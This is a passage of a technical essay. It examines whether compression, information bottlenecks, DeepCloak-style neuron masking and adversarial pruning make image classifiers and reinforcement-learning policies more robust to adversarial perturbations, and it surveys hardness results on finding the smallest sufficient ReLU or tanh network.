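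Korshunova and colleagues built a small task to check whether training finds the ideal representation. The first input, x₁, ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. The second, x₂, ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The sign of x₁ is therefore the only bit a network needs, and an attacker limited to changes of 1 could reverse it for only a tenth of the inputs. However, the trained bottleneck network also used x₂, and changing x₂ by 1 could fool it. Discarding the surplus information would have made the network more robust in this task, as the surplus view holds, but training did not discard it. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the training algorithm, the approximate penalty and the conflict between the two terms of the objective.

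In other tasks, even a perfect bottleneck would fail to stop attacks. Korshunova and colleagues also used a version of the task by Tsipras and colleagues. It has one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 100 weak features that are more accurate when combined. The table compares two one-bit codes at β = 0.1. The attacker may shift every number by 0.6.

| Code | Information about the label | Objective | Accuracy under attack |
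|---|---|---|---|
| sign of the strong feature | 0.71 bits | 0.61 | 95% |
| sign of the weak features' average | 0.99 bits | 0.89 | 0.13% |

Both codes use one bit, so the fragile one scores better on the objective by the same margin at every β. Korshunova and colleagues expected compression to favour the strong feature. The objective gives no reason to expect this, because it rewards features for how well they predict the label on natural data, regardless of how easily an attacker can change them. Their bottleneck network was more robust than an ordinary one, but only while the noise stayed on during testing.

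Surplus information can therefore contribute to vulnerability, as it does in the first task, but removing it is not enough in general. It is still unclear how much it contributes in image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 15.8% suggests that compression may help, but others trained with the same penalty did much worse. If surplus information were the main cause of vulnerability, those networks should have retained more of it. Comparing each network's surplus with its robust accuracy would be a better test than comparing training methods, if researchers can measure the surplus reliably. The usual estimates are crude. In an MNIST experiment by Westphal and colleagues, they hardly distinguished networks trained under weak attacks from those trained under very strong ones.

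The weaker version of the claim in *One Bit Matters* does hold, but it requires a layer that is minimal on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. Xu and colleagues tried something close to this by calculating their bottleneck terms from attacked images during adversarial training. Accuracy rose or stayed about the same under PGD, the attack used to generate those images, but fell under other attacks. This fits the idea in *One Bit Matters* that a classifier erases only the irrelevant information that appeared in its training data.

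## Does removing neurons and weights stop attacks?

A network trained with a bottleneck penalty has to learn what to discard, and it may fail to. A designer can instead delete neurons or weights directly. Under Wang, Gao and Qi's theory, features that the task doesn't need make a network vulnerable to attack, so a designer could start with those. All three researchers soon tried to remove such features.

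### Masking the features that attacks move

In *DeepCloak*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) attack a set of training images on a trained classifier. They record how much each attack changes each neuron in the last hidden layer, add up these changes over all the images, and permanently set the neurons with the largest totals to zero. The network needs no retraining. The table shows accuracy before and after this masking, under fast gradient sign method attacks of strength 10.

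| Network | Neurons masked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 1% of 256 | 94.30% → 93.72% | 29.61% → 39.23% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 2% of 256 | 94.30% → 91.32% | 29.61% → 42.34% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% of 640 | 95.37% → 94.58% | 25.46% → 29.66% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10% of 512 | 93.63% → 93.40% | 23.60% → 26.32% |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% of 200 | 98.27% → 98.07% | 55.86% → 58.39% |

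In ResNet-164, masking two or three neurons raised accuracy under attack by almost ten points. But masking about five lowered clean accuracy by three points, so those neurons were useful for the task, much like the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. In the VGG network, about 51 neurons were dispensable, but masking them hardly improved accuracy under attack, perhaps because the remaining neurons carried the same information.

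Even the larger gain may not be real. Gao and colleagues used only a single-step attack and report no attack adapted to the mask. They say they generated attacks for every test image and tried them on each version of the network, which suggests they computed the attacks once, on the unmasked network. An attacker who knows the mask can compute gradients through it and target the remaining neurons.

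DeepCloak's ranking of neurons also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A neuron that outputs x₂ and has an outgoing weight of 20 contributes the same value to the next layer as one that outputs 20x₂ and has an outgoing weight of 1. An attack changes the second neuron's output 20 times as much, so DeepCloak is much more likely to mask it.

### Choosing which weights to keep

Pruning usually removes far more than a few neurons. Piras and colleagues write the choice of which weights to multiply by 1 and which by 0 as a mask m:

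minimise over m the sum of L(θ ⊙ m, x, y), with at most k ones in m

θ ⊙ m stands for the weights after pruning. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network with 10 million weights keeps 1 million at 90% sparsity. Nobody can try every mask, since there are about 17 trillion ways to keep just 10 weights out of 100. The simplest shortcut, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Other methods learn an importance score for each weight and keep the highest-scoring ones. Most methods then train the remaining weights further, which is called fine-tuning.

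Adversarial pruning uses the same limit on k but, like adversarial training, minimises the loss on attacked inputs.

The noisy two-feature task shows how much the choice of loss can matter. Training for accuracy on this task gives the score 4x₁ + 40x₂. Suppose a designer must delete one of the two weights.

| Score | Accuracy | ℓ2 change that fools it on a typical input | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
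| 4x₁ + 40x₂ | 99.8% | 0.2 | 40.2 |
| 40x₂ | 97.7% | 0.1 | 40 |
| 4x₁ | 97.7% | 1 | 4 |

The two pruned classifiers are equally sparse and equally accurate, but one is ten times as hard to fool. Magnitude pruning keeps the fragile feature because ordinary training gave it the larger weight. Pruning for accuracy alone could keep either feature. Adversarial pruning with a budget of 0.2 would keep the more robust feature, x₁.

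### Pruning ordinary networks

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for a general link between sparsity and robustness. They began with linear classifiers, where the effect of sparsity depends on the norm used to measure the attack. Suppose a feature x₁ is 1 or −1 and 100 weaker features are each 0.1 or −0.1, with every sign matching the class. A classifier with a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.1 on each weak feature gives natural inputs a score of 2 or −2. An attacker can flip its answer with a maximum-norm change of just over 0.18 or an ℓ2 change of just over 1.41. If pruning removes the 100 small weights, both thresholds become 1, so the classifier is much harder to fool under the maximum norm but easier to fool under ℓ2.

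For deep networks, Guo and colleagues prove that a bound on the local Lipschitz constant falls, on average, as more weights are randomly deleted. But the distance an input is guaranteed to be able to move without changing the predicted class is the gap between the top two class scores divided by that constant, and deleting weights may shrink the gap too. They conclude that moderate sparsity makes nonlinear networks more robust, but excessive sparsity makes them less robust.

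Other studies conflict. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) contrasts two of them. In one, heavy magnitude pruning substantially reduced robustness. In the other, by Jordão and Pedrini (2021), structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or filters, increased robustness without adversarial training. Piras and colleagues point out that this increase was measured with a single-step attack, which makes it as hard to trust as DeepCloak's result.

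### Pruning adversarially trained networks

When a network is already robust, pruning has the more modest goal of keeping that robustness in a smaller network. Robustness is harder to keep than clean accuracy. *HYDRA* (2020) reports training small VGG networks from scratch at different sparsities. With adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network at 75% sparsity had 0.74 times the robust accuracy of the dense one.

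Pruning a large network works better than training a small one from scratch. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) introduces a method, now known as RADMM, that combines pruning with adversarial training. It reports that a small network trained from scratch cannot be both robust and highly accurate, even if it inherits its starting weights from a large one. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) also found that robustness fell as compression increased, but that a pruned large network was still more robust than an unpruned network with about as many parameters. A shortage of parameters in the final network, which is the concern of the law of robustness, therefore can't fully explain why small networks are less robust, and part of the difficulty lies in training them.

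The 2024 survey by Piras and colleagues covers 26 adversarial pruning methods, nearly all of which rely on adversarial training at some stage. Only nine of the original papers had used AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues found 11 usable implementations, pruned 168 networks with them and tested each network with AutoAttack at 8/255. Where they could compare their results with the original papers' PGD figures at similar sparsities, the PGD figures had overstated robust accuracy by 1.7 to 6.4 points.

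The table shows four methods that prune individual weights from a dense ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Dense network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
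| RADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |

Removing 90% of a network's weights can lower robust accuracy by only 1 to 4 points. But if attackers had been exploiting the deleted weights, robust accuracy should have risen, and in this table it never does. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the damage. At 99% sparsity, PwoA loses 5 points of clean accuracy and more than 20 points of robust accuracy. Elsewhere in the benchmark, robust accuracy did sometimes rise. HYDRA gained a point on a VGG16 network at 90% sparsity, and HARP gained almost four on SVHN at 95%, though the researchers had trouble training several methods on SVHN and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

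Where a method removes weights also matters. Plain magnitude pruning gave the ResNet18 a robust accuracy of 39.69% at 90% sparsity and 30.04% at 99%. When Piras and colleagues varied the sparsity between layers, using a formula that takes little compute, these figures rose to 42.19% and 36.98%, beating some much more elaborate methods. HARP, which learns how much to remove from each layer, was among the best methods overall.

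In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) improve on HARP by choosing importance scores whose mask still works well when the scores shift slightly. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for HARP combined with S2AP.

| Network | Dense | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 81.55 / 49.36 | 81.36 / 50.10 | 82.10 / 50.34 | 82.68 / 49.50 | 81.46 / 42.98 |
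| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.68 / 50.12 | 81.73 / 51.28 | 82.31 / 51.83 | 82.49 / 51.04 | 76.29 / 44.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 60.25 / 36.82 | 62.42 / 34.60 | 55.00 / 25.61 | 43.85 / 22.07 | 34.18 / 15.75 |

The pruned CIFAR-10 networks resist attacks slightly better than the dense ones at up to 95% sparsity, but they also had 100 extra passes of fine-tuning with a technique that itself tends to improve robustness. The ResNet18 before fine-tuning is a fairer test of deletion, because 90% of its weights were gone and the rest still had their original values. Its robust accuracy was 49.60%, compared with 49.36% for the dense network. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so the deleted weights seem to have contributed almost nothing to the vulnerability or to the defence.

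ImageNet leaves much less room for pruning. The ResNet50 lost 2 points of robust accuracy at 80% sparsity and 11 at 90%. Fine-tuning it for only 25 passes may explain part of the loss, but a network that distinguishes a thousand classes probably also needs more of its weights.

Dangarikar and Merkel pruned a small, adversarially trained MNIST network. Removing 80% of its weights lowered accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 only from 91.17% to 89.59%. They also simulated hardware faults by setting randomly chosen weights in the unpruned network to zero. With 80% of the weights zeroed, accuracy fell to about 12% even on clean digits. Pruning differs from these random faults in that it removes the smallest weights and then retrains the rest.

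### How compression can concentrate sensitivity

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that structured compression, in which a few neurons or directions dominate a layer, makes networks easier to attack. The important quantity is the layer's operator norm, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the size of a change in its input. Under the maximum norm, it equals the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. Under ℓ2, it equals the largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions.

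If a layer has 100 neurons with 100 inputs each, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10. The layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is also 10. If 96 of the neurons are set to zero and the Frobenius norm stays the same, the weights into the other four can each be 0.5 or −0.5, and the absolute weights into each of those neurons then add up to 50. The layer can now enlarge a maximum-norm change five times as much as before. Low-rank weights have a similar effect under ℓ2. With the same Frobenius norm, a layer with 100 equal singular values has an operator norm of 1, while a layer with only four equal nonzero singular values has an operator norm of 5.

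Barsbey and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a bound. For a layer with h singular values, of which the largest k hold all but a fraction e of the total,

operator norm ≤ (1 − e)/(1 − b) · (√h/k) · Frobenius norm

where b measures how far the k dominant values fall from the largest to the smallest. In the low-rank example, e and b are 0 and the bound is 25, while the true value is 5. A second theorem multiplies such bounds across layers to limit the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers as a whole. It includes a correction for alignment, because a direction that one layer enlarges does no harm if the next layer ignores it.

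An upper bound can rise without the network becoming more fragile, so the experiments matter more than the bound. In an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, the researchers held the first layer's Frobenius norm fixed and added a penalty that favours a few large singular values. Increasing the penalty made the network easier to prune but sharply reduced its accuracy under attack. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and moved the hidden representation further, as the theory predicts.

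Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in larger image classifiers, including ones trained adversarially from the start. Concentrated networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that work on many images. Making all the weights larger left networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal perturbations, presumably because it creates no shared weak direction. Stevinson and colleagues' account of interference is another reason to expect harm from low-rank layers, since class directions must overlap when there are too few dimensions.

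The argument assumes that the layer's weights keep their overall size as they concentrate. If a designer deletes 96 of the 100 neurons without changing the other four, the remaining weights stay at 0.1 and the operator norm stays at 10. The danger therefore comes from training that prepares a network for compression, or from fine-tuning that enlarges the remaining weights. Careful structured pruning can avoid much of it. In one *S2AP* experiment, a ResNet18 pruned with HARP to use a quarter of the arithmetic had a robust accuracy of 50.36%, about a point above the dense network's. With a fifteenth of the arithmetic, robust accuracy was still 48.63% with HARP but fell to 39.79% with HYDRA.

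### A bound that pruning cannot worsen

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns by trial and error to choose actions. The attacker slightly changes what the policy observes at each step, and the damage is the reward the policy loses as a result. Pedley and colleagues prove that

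reward lost to the attack ≤ C · L̃ · ε

where ε is the perturbation budget and C depends on the size of the rewards and the way the policy chooses its actions. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For the usual activation functions, it is the product, over all layers, of the smaller of two numbers: the layer's Frobenius norm, and the square root of its largest column sum times its largest row sum of absolute weights. Setting a weight to zero cannot raise either number, so pruning never worsens the bound.

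The theorem is correct, but the paper's title claims more than the theorem proves, because a layer's true sensitivity can rise while the bound falls. For example, if a layer's two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, deleting the weight on x₂ in the second neuron has this effect.

| Layer | Bound on sensitivity | True sensitivity (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 1.41 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ | 1.73 | 1.62 |

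After the deletion, both neurons can respond strongly to the same change, which was impossible before. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their global bound can be loose. They also give a tighter bound based on the network's actual sensitivity near each observation, and note that pruning may raise it.

Even a real fall in sensitivity does not guarantee good behaviour. If pruning removes every weight, the policy does the same thing whatever it observes, so an attacker can't make it worse, but it is already useless. Now suppose a policy earns 100 points normally and 60 under attack. If moderate pruning changes these scores to 98 and 70, the loss to the attack falls from 40 to 28 and the policy is better in practice. If heavy pruning changes them to 20 and 15, the loss is only 5, but the policy now earns 15 points under attack instead of 60.

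Pedley and colleagues use a second bound to describe this trade-off. The pruned policy's shortfall under attack, relative to a reference policy, is at most the sum of three terms: the unpruned policy's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost to pruning, and the performance lost to the attack after pruning. Pruning lowers the bound on the last term but raises the middle one, which depends on the total size of the deleted weights and how sensitive the policy is to them. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, is therefore a sensible choice when the aim is to preserve performance.

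Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on three simulated robots, with several attacks and five training runs for each setting. For the hopper, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights were gone. The half-cheetah kept its normal performance until about 70% were gone. For the walker, they report that robustness rose at first and collapsed beyond 50%, but in their summary table the best level for magnitude pruning is 70%, with an average reward under attack 1.24 times the unpruned policy's. The runs varied a lot. With 30% of the weights removed, the worst magnitude-pruned walker earned only about 53% of the unpruned policy's reward under attack. Training also continued between pruning steps and could enlarge the remaining weights, so even the bound was not guaranteed to fall throughout.

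In the noisy two-feature task, too, a better bound does not mean a more robust classifier. Deleting the weight on x₁ lowers the Lipschitz constant from 40.2 to 40, which improves a bound based on that constant. But it also halves the score on a typical input, from 8 to 4, so a perturbation about half as large can fool the classifier.

### Spare weights and surplus information

On CIFAR-10, good methods can remove 90 to 95% of the individual weights from an adversarially trained network with little loss of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, removing even 80% causes some loss. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise reports that compression can preserve robustness if the method takes robustness into account, while naive compression may reduce it. No experiment here convincingly shows that pruning makes an ordinary network robust under strong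 attacks.

These results provide little evidence about surplus information, because removing weights does not necessarily remove information. A layer of 1,000 neurons that copies its 1,000 inputs uses only 1,000 of its million possible weights. Pruning can set the other 99.9% to zero without losing any information. Conversely, a single weight can carry all the influence of a fragile feature, as the 40 does in 4x₁ + 40x₂. Removing that weight would improve robustness far more than removing thousands of idle ones, but it would also lower accuracy by two points. The size of a network does not show which weights carry fragile features, and a method can find them only by measuring how the network's output changes under attack.

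## Can the smallest sufficient network for a task be found?

Pruning a network can show that fewer weights are enough for a task, but it doesn't show the minimum number needed. Raj claims that it is impossible to know the minimal architecture for any given problem. Whether that is true depends on what the designer starts with. A computer can usually find the minimum in principle from a trained network or a finite table of examples, though often not in a practical amount of time. If the designer has only samples from an unknown distribution, parts of the question can't be answered with certainty.

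### Shrinking a network with one hidden layer

The easiest networks to shrink have one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For a single input number x, such a network computes

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

where neuron i has incoming weight bᵢ, constant cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that a smaller network of this kind computes exactly the same function if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

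- a neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing
- a neuron has an incoming weight of zero, so it contributes only a constant
- two neurons have the same incoming weight and constant
- one neuron's incoming weight and constant are the negatives of another's

Each condition comes with a way to remove a neuron. The table applies them to a network with five neurons and d = 0.

| Neuron | Contribution | Step |
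|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 tanh(x + 1) | keep |
| 2 | 3 tanh(x + 1) | merge with neuron 1, giving 5 tanh(x + 1) |
| 3 | tanh(−x − 1) | equals −tanh(x + 1), so merge again, giving 4 tanh(x + 1) |
| 4 | 5 tanh(0x + 0.5) | always 2.31, so add it to d |
| 5 | 0 tanh(2x + 3) | delete |

The result is 4 tanh(x + 1) + 2.31. None of the conditions applies to the remaining neuron, so by Sussmann's theorem one neuron is the minimum. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds the minimum for every network of this type. For h neurons, it takes about h log h steps, little longer than sorting them.

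Trained networks rarely meet the conditions exactly, and randomly chosen weights meet them with probability zero. A network may come close, so Farrugia-Roberts also asks how few neurons would be enough if every weight could first move by up to ε. Suppose three neurons have outgoing weights of 1, the same constant, and incoming weights of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. With ε = 0.05, all three can move to 1.05 and merge. A simple method takes the first neuron as the centre of a group and adds every later neuron within ε of it. If it starts from 1.05, it finds the single group, but if it starts from 1.00, it finds two.

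Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether a given number of neurons is enough is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

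The proof relies on contrived networks, and Farrugia-Roberts points out that the networks people train may be easy cases. People routinely solve many practical cases of NP-complete problems. The method can also miss a much smaller network that computes nearly the same function with quite different weights.

### Comparing ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer, even checking that a smaller network computes the same function is hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that this check takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers above one. For these deeper networks, a proof that two networks differ is easy to verify, but no known algorithm can always confirm in polynomial time that they compute the same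 function.

Their proof converts logical formulas into networks. For example, the formula "not x₁, and either x₁ or x₂" is true only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The function

g(x) = 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

is 1 at (0, 1) and 0 at the other three combinations of 0 and 1. The researchers add a term that is zero at those four points and negative everywhere else, which stops inputs such as (0.5, 0.5) from satisfying a formula halfway. A final ReLU then sets everything that falls well short of 1 to zero. The resulting network has a positive output somewhere if the formula can be true, and outputs zero everywhere if it cannot.

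A logical formula can be encoded as a network that always outputs zero exactly when the formula can never be true. A network that always outputs zero needs no hidden neurons, so a fast method for finding the smallest equivalent network could also be used to check whether a given formula can be true. Checking this is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

The problem remains hard even when some error is allowed. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) shows that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to find the exact minimum number of neurons that a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given ReLU network within a set tolerance. In the proof, the binary digits of the given network's input represent the truth values of a formula's variables, and the network's output rises to 1 where those values make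 the formula true. Ten variables have 1,024 possible combinations of values, and each combination that satisfies the formula produces a spike that may be only about 0.00012 wide. A network without hidden neurons is close enough if there are no spikes, but the approximation needs at least three hidden neurons if there is even one.

The difficulty in Lee's proof thus comes from finding out what the given network computes, not from computing it with as few neurons as possible. Lee concludes that nobody can reach a minimal configuration in polynomial time, but the theorem shows only that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so for every network, assuming P ≠ NP.

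The worst cases may not be rare, however. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives evidence that comparing networks stays hard even when the weights have no special relationships. It is also hard to decide whether one hidden layer could replace two. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), under a standard assumption, the time this takes grows like the size of the problem raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs.

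Restricting the inputs can make the comparison harder. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with only three hidden neurons outputs 0 on every input made of 0s and 1s. If the inputs could be any real numbers, a computer could check each of the few combinations of on and off ReLUs in such a small network. A designer who cares only about photographs also restricts the inputs, but to a set that nobody can define exactly.

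A computer can, in principle, find the smallest ReLU network that computes the same function as a given one. The statement "some network with k hidden neurons computes the same function" involves only real numbers, addition, multiplication and comparison. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement of this kind, and there are finitely many smaller layouts to try. This method is far too slow for a useful network. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, classifies the problem's difficulty. A network is minimal if, for every smaller network, there is an input on which the two differ, which places the problem one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm leaves open whether it is as hard as the hardest problems at that level. The problem may be harder for activation functions built from exponentials, because nobody knows whether an algorithm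 can decide every statement about them.

### Why pruning gives only an upper bound

If a pruned network with 1,000 neurons does the task, the smallest sufficient network has at most 1,000 neurons. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) defines the pruning problem as a search for a subnetwork that has at most a given share of the original network's neurons and a loss at most ε higher than the original's. If no such subnetwork exists, a network of the same size that is not part of the original may still do the task.

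Wurm gives a simple example. A network with two hidden neurons computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Deleting either or both of the hidden neurons changes the function. But the output neuron in this example has no nonlinearity, so it could copy x directly without them. Wurm's other example computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. Deleting either neuron changes the function but deleting both does not, so a designer who tested the neurons one at a time would keep them both.

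A lottery ticket is a small subnetwork that does about as well as the full network when trained alone from its original starting weights. Its size is also an upper bound on the smallest sufficient size. Finding one proves that a network of that size is enough and that training can find suitable weights for it. If a smaller candidate fails, suitable weights may still exist, and training may have failed to find them. The "minimal number of parameters" that Wang and colleagues estimated by setting randomly chosen weights to zero and retraining the rest is an upper bound too, because removing different weights might have left a smaller network that still fitted the data.

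Some upper bounds come with a guarantee. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to narrow a trained network while keeping its output close to the original for every input in a bounded region. It applies to smooth activation functions and keeps at most

(d + k)! / (d! k!)

neurons in a layer, where d is the number of inputs and a larger k allows a closer match. With two inputs and k = 10, that is 66 neurons, however wide the original layer was. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, even k = 2 gives 4.7 million, which is more than such layers have in the first place.

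In practice, greatly compressing a network usually involves slightly changing the function it computes. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that rewriting a network's weights without changing its function saves only a modest amount of storage.

### Fitting a table of examples

A designer may have a table of inputs and correct outputs instead of a trained network. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with two hidden threshold neurons and a threshold output neuron. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights fits a given table, even if all the inputs are 0s and 1s.

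They start from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is to divide a set of items into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. In their example, the items are 1, 2 and 3, and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The table contains a positive example for the empty set, a negative one for each item and a positive one for each listed subset. Dividing the items into {1, 3} and {2} gives two hidden neurons that fit the table.

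| Input | Correct output | −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½ | 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½ | Both on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | + | on | on | yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | − | off | on | no |
| (0, 1, 0) | − | on | off | no |
| (0, 0, 1) | − | off | on | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | + | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1, 1) | + | on | on | yes |

A neuron that is on for (0, 0, 0) and off for both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must also be off for (1, 1, 0), because the effects of the two inputs add up. It would then reject a positive example. The same neuron therefore cannot reject both items 1 and 2, or both items 2 and 3, which is the condition on the groups. Blum and Rivest add six examples and three inputs to rule out other ways of combining the hidden neurons. With hundreds of items and subsets, finding the weights means solving a hard grouping problem.

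Lin and Vitter show in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets* that the problem is NP-complete with one hidden neuron if the output neuron also receives the inputs directly. Without a hidden neuron, it can be solved in polynomial time. Deciding whether a network with at most two neurons in total can fit a table is therefore NP-complete. Even for a single neuron, finding the fewest non-zero weights that can fit a table is NP-hard.

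Fitting is also hard with ReLU neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising squared error is NP-hard for a single ReLU, and for two ReLUs even when some choice of weights fits the data perfectly. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) shows that training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Tarski's algorithm can decide this too, but very slowly.

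Exhaustive search can find the smallest sufficient network when the neurons are threshold units with binary inputs. A threshold neuron with three inputs can compute only 104 of the 256 possible functions, and an output neuron with two inputs can compute 14 of 16. With three inputs, Blum and Rivest's network, which has two hidden neurons, can behave in at most 104 × 104 × 14 = 151,424 ways, and a computer can try them all in a moment. With eight inputs, the limit is about 4 × 10²⁷. If two hidden neurons are not enough, the search tries three, and so on. It must end, because a network with one hidden neuron for each positive example can fit any table without contradictions.

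A larger network that works can be easy to find even when the smallest one is hard to find. Blum and Rivest consider a version of their network whose output neuron computes XOR, which is hard to train. A single neuron can fit any table that this network fits if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and a computer can find its weights in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, the neuron would need 4,950 extra inputs.

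The smallest network for a table may also be wrong about inputs that the table leaves out. Raj's XOR table has six rows and a spurious third input. One network that fits it has two hidden neurons. The first is on if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the second is on if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and the network outputs 1 if only the first is on. This network is right for every input. If the first condition becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1, the network still fits all six rows, but it outputs 0 for (0, 1, 1), where the correct answer is 1. An attacker can therefore fool it by setting x₃ to 1. Both networks are the smallest by neuron count, since no network with a single hidden layer can fit the table with fewer than two hidden neurons. The correct network has fewer non-zero weights, so counting those instead would favour it here.

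### A one-bit answer can need a large network

We can infer little about the minimal network from the minimal representation. Any yes-or-no function has a minimal representation of at most one bit, the answer itself, but computing that bit may require an enormous network. Thirty binary inputs have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible combinations, so there are 2^(2³⁰) different yes-or-no functions of them. A network of fixed layout with W 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^(32W) of these functions, so almost all of them need at least 33.5 million weights.

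Conversely, finding the smallest network for a task would not necessarily remove the surplus information, as the two-neuron XOR network shows.

The counting argument shows that arbitrary functions commonly require large networks, but researchers know or nearly know the minimum size for some tasks besides XOR. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies networks that compute many ANDs of pairs of inputs at once, when only a few inputs are active. For m ANDs, it constructs a network with about √m · log m neurons and proves that any such network needs at least about √(m log m). For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, the minimum is between roughly 4,500 and 20,000 neurons.

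### What samples can and cannot establish

For most real tasks, a designer has only samples of the true function. Any network that computes that function also fits the samples, so the smallest network that fits them gives a lower bound on the size needed. Without assumptions about the unseen inputs, there is no useful upper bound. If a designer has a million examples of a function of 30 binary inputs, more than a billion outputs are still unknown, and almost every way of filling them in requires a network with more than 33 million weights. Raj is right in this sense, but by the same reasoning, nobody can know whether any network is correct on all the unseen inputs.

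The smallest sufficient network can be found in principle if a certain error rate is acceptable. A given layout with 100 weights of 32 bits each allows only finitely many networks. By a standard statistical bound, about 11 million random samples are enough to estimate all their error rates to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. An exhaustive search could then find the smallest network that reaches a chosen accuracy, within that margin, though the search would take far too long to run.

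Certifying a representation is a different problem, because it requires showing that the representation is both sufficient and minimal. Sufficiency is impossible to certify from samples in which no image appears twice, as two cases show. In the first, a coin toss decides the label each time an image is sampled. The image then contains no information about the label, so even a layer with constant output is sufficient. In the second, a separate coin toss for every possible image fixed its label in advance. The image then determines the label, and the constant layer loses one full bit of information about it. Without repeated images, samples from the two cases look exactly alike, so no test can distinguish them.

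Real labels are far more regular than this, and a designer can reasonably assume so. If the input fully determines the label and a classifier that uses only the layer's activations makes no mistakes on 50,000 new images, then its true error rate is below 0.006% with 95% confidence, and the layer is very nearly sufficient. If the classifier is right 94% of the time, the errors on the other 6% may come from ambiguous photographs or from information that the layer has lost.

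Minimality depends on how much information the layer carries about the input, and this amount is awkward to define for a network without randomness. Suppose the input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the layer outputs x itself. Each further binary digit of the output gives another bit of information about the input, so the mutual information is infinite. Researchers can get a finite number by sorting the outputs into bins, but the number depends on which bins they choose.

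| Layer's output | Bin width | Measured information |
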